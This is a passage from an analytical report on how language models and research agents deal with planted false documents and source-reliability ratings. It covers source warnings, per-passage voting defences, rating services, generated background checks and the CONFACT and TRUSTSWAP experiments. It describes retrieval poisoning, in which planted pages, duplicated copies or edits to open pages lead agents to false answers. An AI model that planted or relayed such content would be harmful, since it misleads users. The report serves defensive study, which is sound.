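The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models, and combining the two gave each model its lowest or joint-lowest rate of passing on false documents. This is good evidence that models can use information about a source when they have it. Larger models were not consistently better at this. After a fact-check, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed on 3.3% of the false documents, while the 405-billion-parameter version passed on 20.0%.

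But the prompt made the right decision very easy. It introduced the extra information with the word "However" and labelled it "FACT-CHECK" or "SOURCE WARNING". The model did not have to find this information, decide whether to believe it or weigh it against anything favourable. In practice, somebody has to produce it, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best automatic fact-checking systems get only 60 to 65% of real claims right. Writing an accurate background check on an unfamiliar website is a separate problem from checking claims.

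He also reports no test with true documents. A model that answered no whenever it saw the word "warning" would have scored perfectly, but it would be useless if a system mistakenly attached warnings to true documents. To distinguish good judgement from blanket caution, the experiment would need true documents with favourable background checks and others with unfair warnings.

Without any warning, how often the models relayed false documents depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 relayed all ten false charity appeals but none of the ten false health documents. Almost every model relayed almost every charity appeal, perhaps because a fraudulent appeal reads like a genuine one, whereas a false medical claim may contradict what the model learned in training.

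### Answering from each passage separately

Another kind of defence does not try to identify the false document. It limits how much any single document can do. Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed a version in 2024, and the general procedure is this:

1. The system retrieves *k* passages.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, without seeing the others.
3. A fixed rule combines the answers, for example by choosing the most common one.

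Processing each passage separately stops it from affecting how the model reads the others. A claim that all other sources are out of date can influence only the answer drawn from the page it appears on. According to Schlichtkrull, an attacker who controls *k*′ of the *k* passages cannot hide the information in the others, as long as *k*′ is smaller than *k*. He adds that the model may still base its final answer on the false passages.

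A simple vote picks the answer that the most passages give. Suppose *k*′ of the *k* passages are false and all give the same wrong answer, while *m* genuine passages give the right one. The right answer wins only if *m* is greater than *k*′. At best, every genuine passage answers correctly, so *m* equals *k* − *k*′, and the system can tolerate any number of false passages below half, which means up to four out of ten. If more than half the passages are false, the wrong answer always wins.

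The limit is often lower, because genuine passages may not address the question. If six of the ten passages are genuine but only three of those contain the answer, the four false passages outnumber them and the false answer wins. In the Reddit collection, 72% of the posts were unrelated to the verdict they were supposed to inform.

False documents can also dominate search results even when they are rare on the web. In the study by He and colleagues, false passages equal to 1% of the collection made up about 65% of what DEFAME retrieved. A vote among the retrieved passages would probably have chosen the wrong answer for many claims. False passages made up only about 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet up to 46% of its verdicts flipped. A vote might have prevented many of those errors, but the researchers did not test one.

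A system that counts passages treats them as independent, the same mistake that let ten copies of the clinic's page outweigh the hospital in the odds calculation. The system could allow one vote per publisher, but one person can register several websites. It could also give more weight to reliable sources, if it had a way to rate them.

Voting also prevents a model from correctly answering questions that require combining several documents, because the model reads each passage separately. In the supplier task, no single genuine record contains the answer, so a system that read each passage alone would get an answer only from the false review.

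### How often people would meet such pages

In all the experiments with fabricated documents, the researchers put the false document where the system would find it. The chance that a user gets a false answer this way is roughly

P(the system retrieves a false document) × P(it adopts the content, given that it does).

The experiments estimate how often research agents adopt a false conclusion after finding a document that contains it. If that rate is 54.7% and 1 question in 1,000 leads agents to such a document, about 1 report in 1,800 will be wrong for this reason. If 1 question in 20 does, about 1 report in 37 will be wrong.

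Dong and colleagues offer a partial clue to the first factor. They searched for the kinds of things users ask and found that 380 of 8,933 top results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites with shallow text and no checkable sources. But such sites may contain true information, and a planted page may look much better than a content farm. In another test, they put 1,000 health questions to an agent with and without web search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. This test measured the effect of ordinary search results on one agent, with no known planted pages among them.

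Exposure is also unlikely to be even. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents answering different questions on a topic keep returning to the same pages that anyone can edit, so one false addition could reach many users. People who plant documents will also prefer subjects with few good pages. Average exposure across all searches could therefore be very low even if most answers about one little-known supplement are false.

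## Measuring the reliability of a source

When Schlichtkrull tested source warnings, he supplied them himself, and they were always right. A deployed system has to get its information about sources elsewhere. It can look a publisher up in a list of ratings, use a program trained to imitate those ratings, or search the web for evidence about the publisher and summarise it.

### How rating services reach a score

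NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate news websites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. For each criterion, a site receives either all the points or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
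| Corrects its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable, those from 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions" and those from 75 to 99 "generally credible". If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard tries to contact the publisher before releasing the rating, and publishes any relevant reply.

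The score doesn't measure what share of a site's statements are true. A site that fails the first two criteria because it publishes serious falsehoods, but passes the rest, scores 60, which makes it "credible with exceptions". It would probably also fail on corrections, which would lower its score to 47.5. A careful but anonymous blog that names no owner, editor or writer and has never issued a correction could score 70. A scale like this one therefore doesn't give *r*, the probability that a source is reliable, which the odds model earlier in the report used.

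Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent American website whose reviewers rate outlets separately for political bias and factual reporting. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, requires them to read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. They then calculate a factual score, on which lower is better:

*F* = 0.40*c* + 0.25*s* + 0.25*t* + 0.10*b*.

Here *c* is the number of failed fact checks or confirmed cases of misinformation, up to ten, and *s*, *t* and *b* are marks out of ten for poor sourcing, lack of transparency and one-sidedness. A score of 0 is rated "very high", and anything up to 1.9 is "high". Higher scores are rated, in order, "mostly factual", "mixed", "low" and, from 8.5, "very low".

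The reviewers count failed checks from the past five years, leave out errors the outlet has corrected, and do not divide by the number of stories published. An outlet with four failed checks and perfect marks elsewhere scores 1.6, which is still "high". An outlet that no fact-checker has examined has no failed checks, however inaccurate it is, unless the reviewers find the errors themselves.

Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which adds points for an outlet's political moderation, audience size and age. A small new outlet with "high" factual reporting and a strong political position gets 4 points out of 10 (medium credibility), while a large, centrist, long-established outlet can get 8 (high credibility) with reporting that is only "mostly factual". A debate judge assessing an outlet's accuracy should therefore use the factual rating.

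A third service, Ad Fontes Media, rates individual articles and programmes and combines those ratings into a score for the outlet.

### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains. Besides the three services, the sets include trust ratings that eight professional fact-checkers gave to 60 sites. The paper converts every set to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and finds correlations between sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly.

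| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The raters broadly agree on which sites are better, but they use their scales very differently. A system that treated every site below 0.60 as unreliable would reject 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. This is partly because the fact-checkers' 60 sites included many poor ones. But even for the same site, a cut-off that suits one service may give the wrong result with another.

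The six sets of ratings also agree partly because some of them draw on the same sources. One, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low in credibility. Another combines older lists of problematic sites. The ratings date from 2022, before Media Bias/Fact Check introduced its current method in 2025.

Lin and colleagues then combined the sets into a single score for every domain. Most domains lacked ratings from most sources, so a program estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. The researchers produced several completed versions of the data and kept the one in which the sets agreed most, so the correlations in that version are poor evidence of agreement. The range of 0.32 to 0.86, however, comes from the original ratings. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* applies a similar approach to 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

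Source ratings agree most on easy cases. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on one list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99% of the mainstream sites on another list as reliable. A debate judge needs the most help with sites that fall between these two groups.

*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examines NewsGuard's database over time and across countries and warns against reducing its scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". In *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, Complexity Science Hub's press release about the study, co-author Jana Lasser says that changes in the database can greatly alter how much untrustworthy information researchers appear to find.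 She recommends using the full score where possible. Under NewsGuard's scoring rules, a site with 60 points that stops naming its writers drops to 55, which changes its label from "trustworthy" to "untrustworthy" although its articles may be as accurate as before.

### Charges of political bias

The conservative website InfluenceWatch reports that several right-of-centre critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and marking down conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this, arguing that its criteria are apolitical because there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. That is a fair defence of the corrections criterion, but the 22-point criterion leaves more room for bias because analysts must decide which falsehoods would seriously mislead a reader. Lühring and colleagues found no bias against conservative outlets, according to Complexity Science Hub, where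 several of them work.

Media Bias/Fact Check is also accused of bias against right-leaning sources, because it gives more of them low credibility ratings. Its *About This Data*, updated in July 2026, lists 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility. The site replies that people submit more right-leaning sources for review, that it has documented more than 1,000 sites from right-leaning networks that often imitate local news, and that many low-rated sites on the right spread false claims about vaccines, climate change or elections.

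The number of submissions explains only part of the gap. The database contains 4,172 sources rated at least slightly right of centre and 3,206 rated at least slightly left of it, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, but among low-credibility sources the ratio is 2.3 to 1. Roughly 30% of the right-leaning sources are rated low-credibility, compared with 16% of the left-leaning ones. The other two explanations could account for the remainder if the individual ratings are correct, but the totals can't show whether they are. Comparing raters wouldn't settle this either because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, any bias all the raters share will also appear in their combined score.

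Both services admit some limits. Media Bias/Fact Check states that its method mainly fits American politics and that its ratings are human assessments, not scientific conclusions. NewsGuard concedes that otherwise excellent outlets lose 5 points if they withhold writers' names in countries where journalists are in danger.

### Three gaps in ratings of whole websites

The false hospital page about tick bites had been online for one day when the user asked about vitamin C, so no rating service would have reviewed it. Media Bias/Fact Check requires 10 headlines and 5 stories, which a single-page site could not supply. It also regularly deletes entries for sites that imitate real news brands, so someone who looks one up may find no entry instead of a warning.

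NewsGuard says its *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But a planted page can mislead a model without having any regular readers, and many pages about health or products do not come from news publishers. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 40 sources from the first page of Google results for 20 disputed questions. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of them, but 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information, so only half the sources had an adequate report.

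A system also needs a rule for sites that have no rating. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, left them out of their averages. That works for an audit, but an assistant has to decide whether to use the page. Treating unrated sites as reliable is dangerous. When Lin and colleagues turned the Iffy index into scores, they gave 1.00 to every site not on the list, including whatdoesitmean, which Media Bias/Fact Check had scored at 0.11 and the fact-checkers at 0. Treating unrated sites as unreliable would exclude pages such as a village council's notice about a closed bridge. The most defensible rule is to mark the source as unknown and look for the same fact elsewhere.

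A second gap is that every article on a site inherits the same rating. Lin and colleagues note that poor sites often republish reports from better ones, such as the Associated Press, so an accurate report can carry a low rating. A respected newspaper might also misplace a decimal point and print ten times the safe dose of a vitamin. A debater can overcome a republished report's low rating by finding and quoting the original. Exposing the newspaper's mistake takes evidence about the article itself, such as the trial it describes, because the newspaper's rating would only make the mistake more persuasive.

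The third gap concerns platforms such as YouTube, which can host a university's recorded lecture and the BitConnect video that ScamCourt examined under the same domain. Lin and colleagues excluded twelve such domains from their analysis, including YouTube, Facebook and Medium. NewsGuard describes platforms but doesn't score them, and Vykopal and colleagues classed all social media as "mixed". A judge can't use that label to decide whether to believe the lecture or the video. Rating individual channels would help, and NewsGuard now covers sources on social media and podcast platforms. But anyone can open a new, unrated channel in minutes.

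### Programs that predict a rating

Automatic methods could cover sites that human reviewers have not reached. Schlichtkrull describes research, beginning with Ramy Baly and colleagues in 2018, that trains classifiers to predict an outlet's factuality and political bias from sample articles, the outlet's Wikipedia page and Twitter account, and information about its web domain. The training labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so a classifier that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in that service's judgements.

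These features may also be missing or easy to imitate. A new site has no Wikipedia page, and a forger can copy the style of a reliable site. Other researchers proposed using technical details such as the site's host and security certificates. Those might help identify the false hospital page, whose address was only a day old, but they would not reveal that a long-established clinic is wrong about vitamins.

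Another group of methods needs no human ratings. These methods assume that a site is trustworthy if it provides many true statements, and that a statement is probably true if many trustworthy sites provide it. A program can give every site the same initial trust score, score each statement by the trust of the sites that make it, adjust each site's trust according to the scores of its statements, and repeat until the scores stabilize. Copies mislead this method too, because ten copies of the clinic's page would raise one another's trust scores. Schlichtkrull notes that researchers identified this problem as early as 2009.

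### How a program writes a background check

A classifier outputs only a label. Schlichtkrull proposed having a model write a media background check, a short summary of what is known about an outlet's ownership, funding, record and leanings. A reader can then decide which facts matter for a given claim. For example, it matters more that a site sells vitamins when the claim is about Lyme disease than when it is about an election.

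Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed the ratings and used the remaining text as reference answers. His system relied on Google searches, which cost money and return different results over time. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) replaces the live search with a fixed collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets drawn at random from Schlichtkrull's test set. The researchers plan to release the collection once their paper is accepted.

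The collection contains the top ten results from each Google search for an outlet's name together with words such as "funding", "ownership" and "bias". It also includes pages that Media Bias/Fact Check had cited in its own reports, but excludes pages likely to repeat that service's conclusions. A model then produces a check.

1. It writes a first version from memory, given only the outlet's name.
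2. A keyword search runs six queries on the collection, covering ownership, funding, general description, political leaning, failed fact checks and retracted articles. It returns the 30 best matches for each.
3. A smaller model reads those documents and extracts passages that answer matching questions, such as "How is this outlet funded?"
4. The first model adds the extracted passages to its check one at a time. Its instructions tell it not to delete anything.

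The last instruction preserves earlier mistakes as well as earlier facts. One check of a Boston television station first reported no notable failed fact checks, then added that a series on media bias had cited the station for distorting facts. Nichols and colleagues found three explicit contradictions in 108 checks. In seven others, a small Mistral model dropped the opening points during an update. One of these had "1-9: Same as previous response" where the owner and funding should have been.

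### How good the checks are

Schlichtkrull measured quality by comparing each generated check with the Media Bias/Fact Check report. GPT-3.5 filled in 42 templates from the report, such as "_ owns the outlet", and classified each text as supporting or contradicting each resulting statement. Fact recall is the share of statements on which the two texts agree. The error rate is the share that one text supports and the other contradicts.

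In one set of tests, GPT-3.5 had a fact recall of 22.7% from memory and 26.1% with Google. The measure is noisy, since comparing the human reports with themselves gave a recall of 84.1% instead of 100% and an error rate of 3.4% instead of 0%. In a sample of ten reports, the templates captured only about 60% of the facts. The scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for judging how complete a check is.

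Nichols and colleagues used the same measure on eight models. Four of them appear here.

| Model | Fact recall, memory only | With MEDIAREF | Error rate, memory only | With MEDIAREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The collection improved recall for seven of the eight models, but never by more than about 3 points, and the error rate rose for five. These gains are small given that the collection includes pages the human reviewers had relied on. Much of the difficulty seems to be in finding the right passage and using it.

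Measuring recall also assumes that the human report is correct. The Media Bias/Fact Check report on Natural News, a site that promotes pseudoscience, lists online advertising as the site's source of funding. Schlichtkrull's system wrote that the site makes most of its money from selling health supplements. This could count as an error, but if true, it is more useful than the advertising detail to anyone checking a health claim.

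Two of the *MEDIAREF* researchers also read the 108 checks, without knowing which of four models had written each one. Most were clear and relevant, but fewer gave readers specific reasons to trust or distrust the outlet. Checks of local newspapers scored worst. Of the 34 local outlets, 71% scored no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness and 80% no more than 1 for verifiability. One check cited the lack of any public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact check, which may mean only that nobody had checked it. The researchers judged how easily a reader could confirm the statements but did not look them up, so a specific but false statement could score well for verifiability.

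Background checks on sources seem to make it easier for people to decide which source to trust. Schlichtkrull asked 11 researchers to answer questions using two web pages that disagreed, sometimes with background checks. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without them (p = 0.004). He does not report whether they chose the right source more often, and a confidently worded but mistaken check could make the decision feel just as easy.

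### Sources about sources

A background check quotes web pages, which may themselves be unreliable. Schlichtkrull acknowledges this and suggests letting users expand a check and investigate the sources that matter to them, which leaves users to decide when to stop.

MEDIAREF's fixed collection lets every research team work from the same documents, so a difference in results comes from the model and not from a change in Google's rankings. It also keeps out any flattering articles the vitamin clinic later publishes about itself.

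But the collection can still include unreliable articles published before the collection date. Nichols and colleagues chose pages by their position in Google's results and by whether Media Bias/Fact Check had cited them, but did not rate each page's reliability. They acknowledge that search rankings may introduce bias and that their filter may miss poor sources. A flattering profile paid for by an outlet's owner could therefore supply the answer to "Who owns this outlet?" The collection also becomes outdated when an outlet changes owners. Repeating the searches would update it but could also bring in newly planted pages.

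Neither the collection nor a live search would necessarily help with the false hospital page, because the queries use the source's name and the page carries the name of a real university hospital. A search for that name would return accurate documents about the real hospital. The model would then write a favourable check that described the hospital correctly but applied to a page the hospital did not publish. To avoid this, a system has to confirm who controls the web address before it looks up the publisher's reputation.

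## Experiments on how models use information about a source

Even when a system has confirmed who controls a web address and found a fair rating of the publisher, the model still has to use that information well. Several experiments have examined what models do with it, starting with models that are given no publisher rating.

### What models do without a rating

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which of two conflicting web pages a model follows. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

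The researchers then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone left its win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a first line that said the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially, and someone who plants a page could add such a line too.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was by itself. These ratings had little to do with which of the competing passages the models' answers agreed with, so they are a poor way to predict a model's answers.

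The models in this experiment, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. Some newer systems, such as the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, do respond to style, but those agents had a different task, so this does not directly overturn the earlier result.

Wan and colleagues left out each page's address and date. Their models could react to references and tone but had no direct information about the publisher.

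In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models rated the credibility of vague statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. One was an invitation to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". On a seven-point scale, people had rated such statements 4.34 when they came from the scientist and 3.69 when they came from the spiritual leader.

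Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of the human participants, which gave twelve comparisons. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of them, and the other two were nearly tied. When Guan wrote equally empty statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's rating fell in all twelve, and the scientist scored higher in ten.

The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. It does suggest that models favour speakers whose field matches the subject. That can be sensible, but it would also lead them to favour the vitamin clinic on vitamins.

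In another of Guan's experiments, people became less confident in both religious and scientific beliefs when a trusted expert said that the mechanism behind the belief was a mystery. Models playing those same people became less confident in the scientific beliefs but barely changed their confidence in the religious ones. This is a reason to be cautious about using models with personas in place of human debate judges.

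Guan also tested how far a good record on one subject carries over to another. In an invented village, two people forecast the river level each week. According to a log, one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other events, such as a recurring fever. The table shows how many more points, out of 100, a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

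| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes, such as dirty goat pens | Spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The models already gave claims about spirits very low ratings, so there was little room for a difference. When Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for four of the five models that had shown a clear one, but closed for Qwen.

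The results for natural causes matter more for fact-checking. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted the better forecaster as much about fevers as about the river, although skill at predicting water levels is weak evidence of medical knowledge. A model that carries trust from one subject to another this readily might believe the vitamin clinic about Lyme disease because the clinic is right about its own opening hours.

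### Supplying ratings when pages disagree

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether source ratings help models choose between conflicting pages. Its dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which GPT-4 judged that Google had returned pages on both sides. One claim is that Paul Pogba quit international football over remarks by the French president. The Mehr News Agency, which Media Bias/Fact Check considers untrustworthy, repeated the story, while the BBC reported that Pogba called it fake.

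The researchers used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check at three different stages:

- Before ranking, the system removed pages from sources with low ratings.
- During ranking, it added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score.
- When the model answered, it placed a description of the source beside each passage.

The table gives accuracy, then macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on true claims and on false ones, so a model cannot score well by calling everything false.

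| Use of ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / 46.0 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| None, majority vote over passages | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Low-rated sources removed | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Score added to ranking | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Score rounded to 0 or 1, then added | 68.1 / 63.6 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 74.5 / 67.7 |
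| Description shown, direct answer | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Description shown, reasoning before the answer | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Description shown, instruction to discount unreliable sources | 74.5 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 70.1 | 73.7 / 69.0 |
| Description shown, separate answers then combined | 76.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |

The macro-F1 of 46.0 for Qwen-2's direct answers is probably a misprint, because removing low-rated sources left its accuracy the same but gave a macro-F1 of 69.9.

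Majority voting looks accurate only because 486 of the 611 claims are false. A program that called every claim false would be right 79.5% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 44. Majority voting scored barely higher, so it must have missed nearly all the true claims.

Showing the model a description of each source worked best, but the gains were small. Ge and colleagues report improvements of up to 10 points in macro-F1, but some of that comes from differences between the prompts they compared. With similar prompts, adding the descriptions changed accuracy by −2.5 to +2.3 points and helped in seven of nine comparisons.

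All three models were less accurate with credibility scores in the ranking than when they answered directly without ratings. A highly credible page may contain little information about the claim, and it can push a more useful page out of the few passages the model reads. Removing low-rated sources made almost no difference.

Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated every source, so the researchers also added model-written background checks for the unrated ones, with no clear improvement. In one test, four researchers judged 20 claims and were right 49.5% of the time without descriptions, 50.3% with the Media Bias/Fact Check descriptions and 48.5% when the model-written ones were added. The test was too small for these differences to be meaningful.

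The test may also overstate how useful the ratings are. CONFACT's claims come from collections of professional fact-checks, and Media Bias/Fact Check lowers a site's rating for failed fact checks. Some sites may therefore have had low ratings partly because they published the claims in the test. A rating would be less useful for a new claim that nobody has checked.

### Exchanging the labels

CONFACT measures whether ratings improve accuracy, but not how a model uses them. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of ratings with a test called TRUSTSWAP. They gave models 1,584 claims from three datasets, including 400 from CONFACT. Each piece of evidence came with its source's web address and a reliability label (HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN).

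The test has four steps:

1. The model reads the claim and the labelled evidence. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it.
2. The model also states its confidence and says whether it needs to search for more evidence.
3. The researchers change every HIGH label to LOW and every LOW label to HIGH. They leave everything else as it was, including the web addresses.
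4. The model answers again, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Su and colleagues hold that source labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search, but never its verdict. In 49 of 50 comparisons, models became less confident and asked for more evidence when exchanging the labels lowered them, and did the opposite when it raised them, as intended.

The exchange often changed the verdicts too. Su and colleagues counted only cases in which the model stated a confidence of at least 0.7 before or after the exchange. Across all the datasets and prompts, the exchange changed 4% to 23% of these verdicts for the Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% for Veri-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained to check claims. Su and colleagues used their own prompts with Veri-R1, so its figures may not reflect how it performs in its own system.

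A verdict can either reverse, from "supports" to "refutes" or vice versa, or switch to or from "not enough information". The table shows these two kinds of change separately for 984 real-world claims with a neutral prompt.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversals | To or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, further trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
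| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, further trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

The further training was a short course of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and useful citations. It did not mention labels, but it still made the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to them. In the training data, every claim with a LOW source was false, so the model could have learned to associate LOW labels with false claims. But reversals became less common after training. The extra changes all involved "not enough information", which the model also gave more often overall (26% of claims, up from 16%).

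One of the paper's examples is the claim that the US immigration agency ICE removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's own website, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the further-trained 4-billion-parameter model returned "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 and requested no more evidence. With LOW labels, it returned "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5 and requested a search. This happened in all five training runs.

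Su and colleagues count the lower confidence and the search request as correct and the new verdict as a mistake. But a careful person who heard that the only source was unreliable might well give the same answer. The model's input also showed that the figures came from ice.gov, which was some reason to doubt the LOW label.

Reversed verdicts are harder to defend. Another claim was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Only one label changed, from LOW to HIGH, on a Facebook post that said the church's pastor had mentioned social distancing. The model's verdict then changed from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 each time. The second verdict was correct, but the evidence had already contradicted the claim before the label changed, because another item said the church was limiting attendance because of social distancing.

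For the further-trained 4-billion-parameter model, 74% of reversals happened where the exchange lowered labels and raised none. Su and colleagues argue that no sensible weighing of reliability could explain these reversals. That is true if every source had a HIGH label, because weakening all the evidence should not change which side it supports. But the group also includes claims with both HIGH and MEDIUM sources, and the exchange leaves MEDIUM labels unchanged, so it could shift the balance of evidence for those claims.

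Suppose a HIGH source denies a claim and a MEDIUM source asserts it, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in the odds model used earlier. The denial multiplies the odds against the claim by 19, and the assertion multiplies the odds for it by 3, so the claim is probably false (86%). If the HIGH source becomes LOW, with a reliability of 0.2, its multiplier falls to 1.5 and the claim is probably true (67%). A model that uses the labels correctly should therefore reverse its verdict. The researchers do not say how many reversals came from cases like this.

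They also tried telling the models not to let labels decide the verdict. The share of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, and for the further-trained 4-billion-parameter model it went from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all these changes involved the verdict "not enough information". The same prompt included advice to ask for more evidence "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only LOW sources were available, so the models may just have been following that advice.

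### Training models to ignore the exchange

Since instructions did not help, Su and colleagues changed the training. Their method, trust-swap augmentation, includes each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped labels, and gives both versions the same correct verdict. The model earns no reward for changing its verdict when the labels are swapped, but nothing in the training stops its confidence or search requests from changing.

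For the 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of changed verdicts on the real-world claims from 8.9% to 7.8%, or from about 72 verdicts to 66. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt, where it ranged from 7% to 35% of the original rate. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the model still adjusted its confidence and search requests. The reduction also appeared when the researchers removed the labels, which the model had not seen in training.

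The entire improvement came from fewer switches to or from "not enough information". Reversals stayed at 1.9%. The new method did not reliably fix any of the 29 claims on which the verdict had changed in at least four of the five original training runs.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts fell from 15.0% to 14.7%, which could easily be chance, and none of the six combinations showed a significant reduction. Reversals rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.0%. The larger model trained with smaller adjustments at each step, which may have weakened the effect, but nobody has tested this explanation.

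### What a label should change

Other researchers disagree with the rule behind TRUSTSWAP and want reliability to shape the answer itself. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Credibility-aware generation, which Ruotong Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to treat passages differently according to the credibility indicators attached to them. CrAM, which Boyi Deng and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the weight a model gives to low-credibility documents while it writes.

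Su and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that labels can be wrong, out of date or forged, and that a model can express its doubts through its confidence and search requests without changing the verdict. They accept that other rules are defensible, including a weaker one that lets a model switch to "not enough information" but not reverse its verdict.

If the only evidence for the claim that vitamin C prevents Lyme disease is the vitamin clinic's page with a LOW label, the model should answer "supports" with low confidence and ask to search under Su and colleagues' rule. A model that based its answer partly on reliability would probably answer "not enough information".

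Much of the disagreement depends on what the verdict means. Under TRUSTSWAP's neutral prompt, the model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and the clinic's page does support it, however unreliable the clinic is. But a user wants to know whether vitamin C works, and may read "supports" as "yes" without noticing the low confidence.

If the verdict is meant to reflect whether the claim is true, a source's label sometimes has to change the verdict. Suppose only 1 in 20 claims of this kind is true. Finding the claim on a page with a reliability of 0.2 raises the probability that it is true to about 7%, so it is still probably false. The same sentence from a source with a reliability of 0.95 would raise the probability to 67%, making the claim probably true.

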